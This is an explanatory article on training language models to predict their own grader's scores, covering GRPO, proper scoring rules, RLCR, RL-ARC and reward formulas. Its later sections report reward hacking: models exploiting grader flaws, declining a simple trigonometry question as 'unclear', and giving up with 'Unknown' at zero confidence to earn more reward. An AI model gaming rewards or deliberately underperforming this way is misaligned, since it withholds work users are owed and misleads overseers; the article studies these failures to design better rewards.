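# Rewarding a model for predicting its own grader's scores

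## How a model comes to be rewarded for predicting its own grade

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Developers first train the model to imitate a very large body of text. Many then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring process rates the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated attempts more probable. Some training methods also require the model to include with its answer a number for how good the answer is. The model gets extra reward when that number is close to the scoring process's rating.

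The generator is the model being trained, and it writes both the answer and the self-assessment. The grader scores the answer and can be an answer key, a set of tests that a program has to pass, or another model. A grader that is a trained language model is also called a verifier. The grade is the grader's score, and the self-score is the number the generator gives its own answer, either as a predicted grade or as a probability of being correct.

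### Training from scores

Most systems in this field use the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of outputs. GRPO calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the output's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

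When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, nothing in training discourages overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this scheme gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an abstention no more than an error. Guessing therefore never scores lower than admitting ignorance. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. Its average confidence on problems from AIME 2024, a competition for school students, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but the trained model still solved only about two in five problems.

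### What self-scores are for

Developers want self-scores because the grader is usually unavailable once a model is in use. A customer's question comes without an answer key, and calling a second model takes time and money. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) lists decisions that a good self-score would support: picking the best of several samples, deferring when the expected grade is low, and passing a hard prompt to a stronger model. The paper leaves testing these uses to later work. Damani and colleagues tested one of them. They sampled several answers per question and weighted each answer's vote by its self-score. Across seven datasets, this was more accurate than a plain majority vote or taking the single answer with the highest self-score.

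A model can also use self-scores to decide when to stop revising. In the theorem-proving system of *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the generator rewrites a proof until it gives the proof full marks or runs out of attempts. Self-scores can also save computation. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the self-score before the answer, so that a system can send a question elsewhere without waiting for a full response. On mathematics problems, the model gave its self-score after about 10 tokens, compared with about 840 for a model that answers first and more than 9,500 for a vote among repeated samples.

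Choosing among samples requires only that better answers get higher self-scores. A rule such as "defer below 0.5" requires the scores themselves to be accurate, since a model whose self-scores are all above 0.9 will never defer. In every case, the user cares whether the answer is actually good.

### The reward and its target

The methods differ in detail but share a common shape. Let g be the grade and s the self-score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is then

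R = a × g + b × A(s, g)

where A is some function that rises as s comes closer to g. The term a × g is the quality reward and the term b × A(s, g) is the agreement reward. The weights a and b set their relative importance. Damani and colleagues weight the two equally, while Zhang and colleagues use 0.7 and 0.3.

A is commonly either linear, such as 1 − |s − g|, or a squared penalty, −(s − g)². The two have different consequences when the grade is pass or fail. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of passing. The average squared penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for a self-score of 0.7, and 0.30 for a self-score of 1. In general, if the chance of passing is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s². Its derivative with respect to s is 2(s − p), so the penalty is smallest at s = p.

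A formula is a proper scoring rule if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule for pass-or-fail outcomes. If p is the true probability of passing and s is the self-score, the expected difference is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. This is a straight line in s, so its minimum lies at one end of the range. When p is 0.7, a self-score of 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while a self-score of 1 gives only 0.30. Training on the absolute difference therefore rewards a generator for rounding its self-scores to 0 or 1. Ma and colleagues use the absolute difference but reduce the problem by using a blend of each output's own grade and its group's average grade as the target.

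What a proper scoring rule secures is honesty about the event that it scores, and in training that event is the grade. If a grader passes nine in ten answers of some kind and only six in ten are correct, the best-paid self-score is 0.9. It is therefore important to keep three comparisons apart:

- Self-score against grade, or calibration to the grader: how well the generator predicts its rating.
- Grade against truth: how often the grader is right.
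- Self-score against truth, or calibration to the truth: how well the self-score matches actual correctness, which someone has to establish independently of the training grader.

The agreement reward depends only on the match between the self-score and the grade, g. The formula's only measure of whether an answer is correct is g, which serves as both the reward for the answer and the target of the prediction. This makes the reward circular. If a generator has learned which kind of flawed answer its grader accepts, it earns the quality reward for giving that answer and the agreement reward for predicting that it will pass. The grader's mistake never shows up as disagreement because the self-score matches the mistaken grade.

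How accurate self-scores become through agreement with the grader depends on the grader's own error. Let t be the truth, again 0 or 1. By the triangle inequality, the self-score's error |s − t| differs from the grader's error |g − t| by at most |s − g|, and the same holds for averages over many answers. So as training shrinks the gap between self-score and grade, the self-score's average error approaches the grader's. If the grader is a perfect answer key, that error is zero, and learning to agree is the same as learning to be accurate. If it is a verifier whose grades are off by 0.2 on average, self-scores that agree with it perfectly are also off by 0.2 on average. A generator with worse judgement than its grader therefore improves, while one with better judgement gets worse. The verifier's error can also grow during training, because the generator's answers change and the verifier may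 be less reliable on the new ones. This growing gap between grades and truth is known as drift.

### Measuring self-scores

Mean absolute error and the Brier score are two of the four measures that recur in the literature. Mean absolute error is the average of |s − g|, or of |s − t| where the truth is available. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and an outcome of 0 or 1, which is the squared penalty from above used as an evaluation measure. Lower is better for both.

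To compute expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into bins by self-score (Damani and colleagues use ten bins), takes the gap between the average self-score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. An ECE of zero is ideal. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well the self-scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has a higher self-score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

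Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them correct, and assigns each a self-score of 0.8. All ten fall in one bin, where the gap between self-score and accuracy is 0.8 − 0.6, so ECE is 0.2. The Brier score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. The table compares this case with three other ways of scoring the same ten answers.

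| Self-scores for ten answers, six correct | Mean absolute error | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| All 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| All 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the correct, 0.7 for the wrong | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.0 |

Stating 0.6 for every answer gives a perfect ECE but doesn't help tell good answers from bad. The self-scores in the last row rank every right answer above every wrong one, but they are poorly calibrated, since the wrong answers still get 0.7. Mean absolute error is lower for always stating 1.0, which is overconfident, than for always stating the calibrated 0.6, so it has the same defect as the linear reward.

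ECE can also improve for reasons unrelated to self-assessment. Ma and colleagues warn that it may fall trivially as accuracy rises, because the accuracy of a model that always claims near-certainty gets closer to its stated confidence. Figures from Li and colleagues seem to show this. When they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for correctness alone, its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 14% to 31%, and the ECE of its stated confidence fell by nearly as much, from 0.77 to 0.62. Its AUROC stayed at 0.52, so it had become no better at recognising its own errors.

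All four measures can use either the grade or the truth as their reference. Suppose the grader passed the six correct answers and two of the four wrong ones. Ten self-scores of 0.8 would then have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16 against the grades, but an ECE of 0.2 and a Brier score of 0.28 against the truth.

Papers often compare a model's predictions only with grades. Zhang and colleagues use "calibration" to mean agreement with the scores of a language-model judge. They repeat the measurement with two judges not used in training, which is a useful check against overfitting to one judge, but they acknowledge that this does not establish agreement with people. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians assess their strongest final proofs, but much of their evidence on self-scores comes from their own verifier. Predictions that match the grades may well also match the truth, but how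 closely depends on the grader's accuracy, which has to be measured separately.

### Which tokens the reward changes

In practice, the agreement reward shapes the answer as well as the self-score. Credit assignment is the problem of determining which parts of an output a reward strengthens or weakens, and standard GRPO handles it crudely. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on step-by-step supervision, notes that standard GRPO gives every step of an output the same advantage.

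The table shows the effect in an invented group of four outputs to one prompt. The reward is g − (s − g)², from Damani and colleagues, where s is the self-score and the grade g is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column gives the advantage that the self-score tokens would receive if only the agreement reward applied to them.

| Output | Reward | Advantage for all tokens | Advantage for self-score tokens under a separate reward |
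|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, self-score 0.9 | 0.99 | +1.08 | +0.80 |
| Correct, self-score 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.74 | +0.06 |
| Wrong, self-score 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.48 | −1.65 |
| Wrong, self-score 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.34 | +0.80 |

The self-score of 0.1 was an excellent prediction of the wrong answer's grade. When a single reward covers the whole output, training still makes that prediction less probable, because the answer before it was wrong. This particular distortion should roughly average out over many samples and add mostly noise, since a given wrong answer gets the same quality reward whichever number follows it.

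The agreement reward favours answers whose grade is easy to predict, even when the self-score is perfectly honest. With an honest self-score, an answer with chance p of passing incurs an average squared penalty of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.09 for a chance of nine in ten or one in ten, and zero for an answer that is certain to fail. Because a hopeless answer is as easy to predict as a perfect one, only the quality reward distinguishes between them.

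Li and colleagues trained a model for one pass through the data on correctness, then for another on agreement alone, with no quality reward. In the second pass, the target for the self-score was the share of correct answers in the group. The agreement reward rose, but response length collapsed. When asked to evaluate a simple fraction of sines and cosines given that tan α = 2, the model stated a confidence of 0.005 and then declined to answer, saying the instruction was unclear. Its prediction was very accurate because it gave no answer that could be marked correct.

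An obvious remedy is to keep the quality reward but apply each reward only to the tokens it concerns. Li and colleagues compute separate advantages for the self-score and answer segments of each output, and Ma and colleagues do much the same. Their results on whether the separation helps are not entirely consistent. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Ma and colleagues report 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 with separate rewards, against 57.3% and 0.258 without the separation. Li and colleagues, who also trained on mathematics, found the joint reward slightly better there, with 52.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.09, against 49.9% and 0.12 with separate rewards. On programming tasks that were not part of the training, they found equal accuracy with both methods, but separate rewards gave an ECE of 0.15 instead of 0.23 and an AUROC of 0.74 instead of 0.52. The two studies use different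 base models, agreement formulas and orderings of answer and self-score, so it is hard to say what explains the discrepancy.

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for separation. They derive that in an overconfident model whose correct outputs tend to carry higher confidence, the parameter change that most improves accuracy points partly against the one that most improves calibration. Intuitively, reinforcing correct outputs raises confidence that is already too high. However, the derivation treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target when it computes the calibration change. Raising accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict is probably milder than the formula implies.

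*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), which builds on the scheme of Ma and colleagues, trains calibration and text with separate objectives that update the same parameters, but credits each reward only to its own part of the output. Because the parameters are shared, an update aimed at the self-score can still change the answers as a side effect, even though the reward no longer encourages this. Even with this separation, the self-score tokens are still rewarded for matching the grade.

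Another limit, noted in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that in this kind of training the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce. If a generator answers a hard question eight times, wrongly each time and always with a self-score of 0.95, none of the outputs has the lower self-score that would have received a higher reward. The rewards are all identical, so the advantages are all zero and the overconfidence remains.

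## Confidence rewarded against an answer key (RLCR)

Self-scores are most likely to reflect whether an answer is correct when the grader has an answer key. Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in July 2025, uses such a grader. The generator reasons about a question, answers it, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and ends with a confidence between 0 and 1. A program then compares the answer with the stored one and grades it 1 or 0.

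### What the reward pays for

The reward is g − (s − g)², the grade minus the squared gap between the self-score and the grade. Suppose an answer has chance p of being correct, so that its expected quality reward is p. The best self-score is also p, which leaves an expected penalty of p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p over the whole range from 0 to 1, an answer with a better chance of being correct always has a higher expected reward. Theorem 1 of the RLCR paper states the result in two parts:

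- For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the self-score equals the answer's chance of being correct.
- Among answers with such self-scores, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be correct.

The generator therefore can't gain by choosing a worse answer whose failure is easier to predict. This guarantee depends on using a squared penalty and giving it the same weight as the quality reward. It can fail with a logarithmic penalty or a smaller quality reward.

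The theorem identifies the best possible behaviour but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR also gives less reward for progress on hard questions and more for progress on easy ones. Raising an answer's chance of being correct from 0.1 to 0.2 increases p² by only 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases p² by 0.17. A plain correctness reward would rise by 0.10 in both cases.

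The proof uses an "arbitrary binary correctness signal", so it holds just as well for a careless grader as for a perfect one.

### Training and results

Damani and colleagues used a modified form of GRPO to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. One set of runs used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions that each require combining information from two paragraphs. The model received eight paragraphs per question. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so low confidence was often justified. Another set of runs used 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics collection.

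The comparison model trained on correctness alone and gave a self-score only when prompted for one at test time.

| Test questions | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE before training | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, both relevant paragraphs present | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs removed as in training | 46.0% | 44.4% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
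| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Three mathematics datasets, after mathematics training | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five other datasets, after mathematics training | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The accuracy differences on HotpotQA are well within the margin of error (about three percentage points with all paragraphs present), but the fall in ECE is far too large to be noise.

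An ECE of 0.03 is only limited evidence that the confidence scores are useful, because always stating 0.62 would give an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of about 0.24. RLCR's Brier score on the same questions was 0.21, with an AUROC of 0.69. Much of the improvement on these questions comes from getting the average confidence right, and a smaller part from telling good answers from bad. When paragraphs were missing, the AUROC was 0.80, perhaps because a missing paragraph is an easy warning sign to spot.

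Damani and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. On HotpotQA this classifier came close to RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07. On mathematics it matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR's clearest advantages are that it needs only one model and that, after training on HotpotQA, its self-scores were more informative on unfamiliar datasets, with an AUROC of 0.68 against the classifier's 0.58.

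The reward seems to matter more than the written analysis. The RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when it skipped the analysis, while the correctness-only model's ECE was still 0.34 when it wrote one. How much RLCR helps depends on the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for correctness-only training. The gap was smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B, at 0.23 compared with 0.36.

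### Why correctness-only training breeds overconfidence

A reward for correctness alone never penalises guessing. When a guess is correct, training makes the whole output more probable, including any reasoning that presents the guess as settled. In these experiments, the model trained only for correctness gave nearly all its HotpotQA answers confidence scores between 0.9 and 1.0. The scores had an AUROC of 0.50, so they were no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

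In the table, correctness-only training improved calibration on HotpotQA but worsened it on the six unfamiliar datasets. The base model was already badly overconfident on HotpotQA, and training lowered its ECE there because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On the unfamiliar datasets, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 because the model became more confident while its accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%.

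The training algorithm can itself cause overconfidence, even under a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict uncertain yes-or-no outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. Standard GRPO made the predicted probabilities too extreme, and removing the division by the group's standard deviation fixed the problem.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and a group contains two predictions of it, 0.90 and 0.95. If the event occurs, the higher prediction scores better by 0.0075. If it doesn't, the higher prediction scores worse by 0.0925. Weighted by probability, the loss is larger than the gain, so training should favour 0.90. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores makes the gain and the loss the same size. Since the gain is nine times as likely, training then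 pushes the prediction towards 1. RLCR's version of GRPO leaves out this division, so the algorithm, as well as the reward, may have contributed to its good results.

### How much truth the answer key holds

The ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA measures calibration to the grader, because Damani and colleagues evaluated the model with the same test they used in training, an exact match between its answer and the stored text. The prompt tells the model that its answer will be checked this way. One of their examples asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the stored answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. Many readers would give this some credit, but the exact-match test gives none, so a confidence of 0 would have earned a higher reward. The model is learning to predict both whether its facts are right and whether its wording will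 match the stored answer.

Mathematical answers raise a similar problem, since the same number can be written in many ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers on a 500-problem benchmark and wrongly accepted none. In one rejected case, the model answered 0.028672 and the reference answer was the equal fraction 448/15625. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that another widely used checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted an answer as correct only when two language models agreed that it was, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake.

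Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, conclude that rule-based answer checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. Results also depend heavily on configuration, with four set-ups of common checkers accepting between 54% and 95% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites. The stored answers can also be wrong. The survey cites errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

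Suppose a checker randomly rejects one correct answer in ten and never accepts a wrong one. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct then has a 72% chance of passing, so a self-score of 0.72 earns the highest expected reward. The generator learns to be slightly underconfident, which is usually safer than being overconfident. If the generator can predict which formats the checker rejects, it can get more reward by writing the answer in an accepted format and keeping the higher self-score.

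Damani and colleagues found that checker errors could destabilise training on mathematics, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which they say can be checked automatically with near-perfect accuracy. This filter makes the grades more accurate, but it also limits the mathematics result to the kind of problem that is easiest to check.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

RLCR's ECE averaged 0.21 on the six datasets outside its HotpotQA training, compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA. The errors went in opposite directions on different datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the model answered 91% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.30. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that, so most of the error must be underconfidence, and the average self-score must have been around 0.6. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, the model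 answered only 12% correctly and had an ECE of 0.34. By the same reasoning, it was mostly overconfident, with an average self-score of around 0.45.

Accuracy differed by almost 80 percentage points between the two datasets, but average confidence differed by only about 15. The model seems to have carried over middling confidence from its training questions and adjusted it too little. A cut-off chosen on HotpotQA, such as "defer below 0.5", would give quite different results on either dataset. The calibration claim therefore holds for questions like those in training, and calibration needs to be measured separately for any new use.

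ECE alone can mislead here. On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-only model had a much better ECE than RLCR (0.09 against 0.30) but a worse AUROC (0.50 against 0.73). Damani and colleagues explain that its reported confidence was nearly 100% everywhere, and its accuracy on this dataset was about 91%. Some of the measured error may also come from grading mistakes, because a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared answers with the key on four of the six datasets.

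One check on a model's confidence needs no answer key. If a question has only one correct answer, the model's confidences in different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled repeated answers and found that the RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets its totals exceeded 1, but by less than the correctness-only model's. A follow-up from the same group, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to list several answers in one output, each with its own confidence. For questions with one correct answer, it adds a reward that enforces a total of at most 1.

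### Adding confidence in the reasoning (RL-ARC)

A correct final answer can rest on faulty reasoning. RLCR gives such an answer full credit and rewards high confidence in it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to address this by having the generator state a second number, r, for its confidence in its reasoning. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

- 0.4 × (s − r)² if the answer is correct, which discourages a gap between confidence in the answer and confidence in the reasoning.
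- 0.15 × r² if the answer is wrong, which discourages confidence in the reasoning that led to it.

They compared the methods by training Qwen2.5-7B on Big-Math. Average ECE on six unfamiliar datasets was 0.16 for RL-ARC and 0.20 for RLCR. Accuracy on mathematics was 56.9% with correctness-only training, 54.8% with RLCR and 56.5% with RL-ARC. Three of the six mathematics benchmarks contain 40 problems or fewer, so accuracy gaps this small may not mean much. The gap was larger with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which reached 52.1% with RLCR and 59.5% with correctness-only training. Training runs can evidently still lose accuracy, even though Theorem 1 rules out a conflict between accuracy and calibration at the optimum.

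RL-ARC's better ECE on unfamiliar questions seems to come largely from lower confidence overall. With Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC on those questions was 0.54, the same as RLCR's, so it was no better at identifying its errors. When Lee and Lee shuffled RL-ARC's self-scores at random among the questions, the ECE rose only to 0.19, still slightly below RLCR's. The reward formula also encourages some understatement, because for an answer with an even chance of being correct, the self-score with the highest expected reward is about 0.47.

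The reward doesn't compare r, the confidence in the reasoning, with any grade of the reasoning. For a given chance that the answer is correct, the expected reward is highest at one value of r (about 0.34 when that chance is 50%), whether or not the reasoning is sound. r can still track the quality of the reasoning indirectly, because sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often. Lee and Lee used a language-model judge to assess the reasoning and found that RL-ARC produced fewer correct answers with faulty reasoning than RLCR did, though they acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

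## Reward formulas that make a wrong answer pay

RLCR gives its squared penalty the same weight as its quality reward, so an answer with a better chance of being correct always has a higher expected reward. With a heavier penalty, an answer that is certain to be wrong can earn more than an honest attempt at a hard question. The generator can write "Unknown" with a self-score of zero and receive no penalty, because it has predicted its own failure exactly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They identify which reward formulas allow it and show that it happens on ordinary training data. The generator doesn't need to plan to fail, because training makes such outputs more probable.

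### Three conditions on a reward formula

A reward scheme, as Tan and colleagues define it, is a pair of functions of the self-score c. A right answer earns f(c) and a wrong answer earns g(c), so g here is a reward and not a grade. For RLCR, f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². If an answer has chance p of being correct, its expected reward is

E(c, p) = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c)

A scheme is non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

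- Interpretability: f(c) rises with c and g(c) falls, so confidence earns more on a right answer and costs more on a wrong one.
- Proper scoring: for every p, E(c, p) is highest at c = p, so the honest self-score earns the most.
- Best effort: E(p, p), the expected reward with an honest self-score, rises with p, so a better answer always earns more than a worse one.

Weaker versions of the conditions allow ties. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one meets only these versions, because the self-score doesn't affect the reward.

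Theorem 1 turns the conditions into a test. Over the full range of self-scores, a scheme is weakly non-hackable if and only if all of the following hold:

- There is a function h(c) equal to both f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c.
- h(c) ≤ 0 for every c.
- As c approaches zero, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

If h(c) is strictly negative everywhere, the scheme is strictly non-hackable.

Proper scoring requires the expected reward to peak at c = p, so its slope there, p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p), must be zero. Rearranging gives the equality in the first line. The slope at any other self-score c is then (c − p) h(c). When h is negative, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards.

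The last line of the theorem ensures best effort. Under proper scoring, the slope of the honest reward E(p, p) is f(p) − g(p), so raising an answer's chance of success increases this reward only where a right answer earns more than a wrong one with the same self-score. Because f rises and g falls, anyone designing a proper reward needs to check only the lowest self-score, where the generator has no confidence in its answer. If a right answer would earn less than a wrong one there, the scheme is hackable.

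Another, more intuitive way to build a non-hackable scheme is to combine many quizzes. Kalai and colleagues proposed a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Suppose there are many such quizzes with different thresholds, and a model that gives itself a score of c enters every quiz whose threshold is below c. A model that scores itself honestly enters only quizzes with a positive expected reward, while one that gives itself zero enters none and earns nothing, so giving up never has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

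Tan and colleagues prove that every weakly non-hackable scheme is a weighted sum of such quizzes plus fixed rewards for right and wrong answers, with the reward for a right answer at least as large as the one for a wrong answer. RLCR's formula gives a quiz with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so lenient quizzes count most. Equal weights give f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid.

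### Where giving up starts to pay

Suppose the quality reward has weight 1 and the squared penalty has weight k. A model that has probability p of answering correctly, and reports p as its self-score, earns p − k p(1 − p) on average. At k = 1, this is RLCR's p². At k = 2 and p = 0.25, it is 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875 = −0.125, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer with a self-score of zero, which earns 0.

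The table shows the rewards for several chances of success, with the self-score always equal to that chance. The last column gives rewards under the correctness reward plus an unweighted logarithmic penalty, so f(c) = 1 + ln c and g(c) = ln(1 − c).

| Chance of success and self-score | Right answer, k = 2 | Wrong answer, k = 2 | Expected reward, k = 2 | Expected reward, k = 1 | Expected reward, logarithmic |
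|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.62 | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | −1.125 | 0.375 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

At k = 2, giving up has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 0.5. With the logarithmic penalty, this threshold rises to about 0.65, so giving up can have the higher expected reward even on questions the generator would get right more than half the time.

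In the first row, a right answer with a self-score of 0.1 gets a reward of −0.62, and a wrong one gets −0.02. If both appear in the same GRPO group, training makes the right answer less probable relative to the wrong one. The two rewards are equal at a self-score of 0.25, where the expected reward is also lowest. Below that point, a small improvement in the answer reduces the expected reward. Between 0.25 and 0.5, a small improvement raises it, but giving up altogether still gives a higher expected reward.

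With a squared penalty of weight k and a self-score of zero, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the scheme is non-hackable when k is 1 or less. Doubling only the penalty in RLCR's reward is the same as doubling the whole reward and then subtracting one point for every right answer. The same test applies to other weightings, such as the one in DeepSeekMath-V2.

A logarithmic penalty always fails the test in theory, because f(c) falls without limit as c approaches zero. In practice, a small weight and a lowest permitted self-score solve the problem. In these experiments, the generator outputs a whole number from 0 to 100, which the training program converts into a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. With the penalty weighted 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a right answer earns 0 at the lowest self-score and more at any higher one, while a wrong answer always earns less than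 0. Tan and colleagues note that Shuford, Albert and Massengill described a similar truncated logarithmic rule in 1966.

### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues had tried hackable formulas but reported no concrete evidence of hacking on practical datasets when training rewarded correctness and calibration together. Tan and colleagues tested thirteen reward schemes on three small open models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on two versions of HotpotQA. The modified version removes paragraphs much as Damani and colleagues did, and labels a question easy if both of its relevant paragraphs remain, medium if one remains, and hard if neither does. Because their computing power was limited, they trained Qwen3-4B on only two of the datasets and Gemma 4 E2B on one.

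The agreement reward applied to the whole output, including the answer, and the algorithm left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table gives test accuracy for five of the schemes.

| Model and dataset | Correctness only | Squared, k = 1 | Squared, k = 2 | Logarithmic, k = 1 | Logarithmic, k = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 63.4% | 66.6% |
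| Qwen2.5-3B, DeepMath-103K | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, modified HotpotQA | 42.0% | 41.7% | 28.6% | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, modified HotpotQA | 43.7% | 41.7% | 37.0% | 33.3% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepMath-103K | 45.3% | 70.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, modified HotpotQA | 39.8% | 41.9% | 29.8% | 42.0% | 43.9% |

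Qwen2.5-3B gave up selectively on modified HotpotQA. Compared with correctness-only training, doubling the squared penalty cut its accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The loss was proportionally largest on the hard questions, where the model was least likely to succeed, as the break-even calculation predicts.

On DeepMath-103K, the same model stopped giving correct answers almost entirely, perhaps because its starting accuracy was low. Before reinforcement learning, it solved only 18% of the easiest third of these problems, compared with 45% of the easiest third of BigMath. If nearly every question starts below the break-even point, giving up earns more reward than trying on nearly all of them, and the model has little chance to improve before it learns to give up.

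Tan and colleagues also removed the quality reward and trained on the squared or logarithmic penalty alone. Accuracy fell to 1% or less in every case.

They detected the hacking by comparing accuracy at each level of difficulty, reading outputs from the end of training, and having two other language models judge whether Qwen3-4B and Gemma had abstained. On the hard questions of modified HotpotQA, one judge classified 6% of Qwen3-4B's responses as abstentions after correctness-only training, 53% after training with the doubled squared penalty, and 66% with the unweighted logarithmic penalty. On easy questions, the rates with these two penalties were only 3% and 7%. The second judge gave somewhat higher figures with the same pattern.

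By the last training step with the doubled penalty, Qwen2.5-3B was choosing question by question whether to answer or give up. The paper shows eight responses to each of three questions, examples it describes as cherry-picked but representative. The model answered the first question all eight times, with confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. It gave up on the second six times and on the third all eight times, with responses such as "Unknown" and "Not provided" and a confidence of 0.

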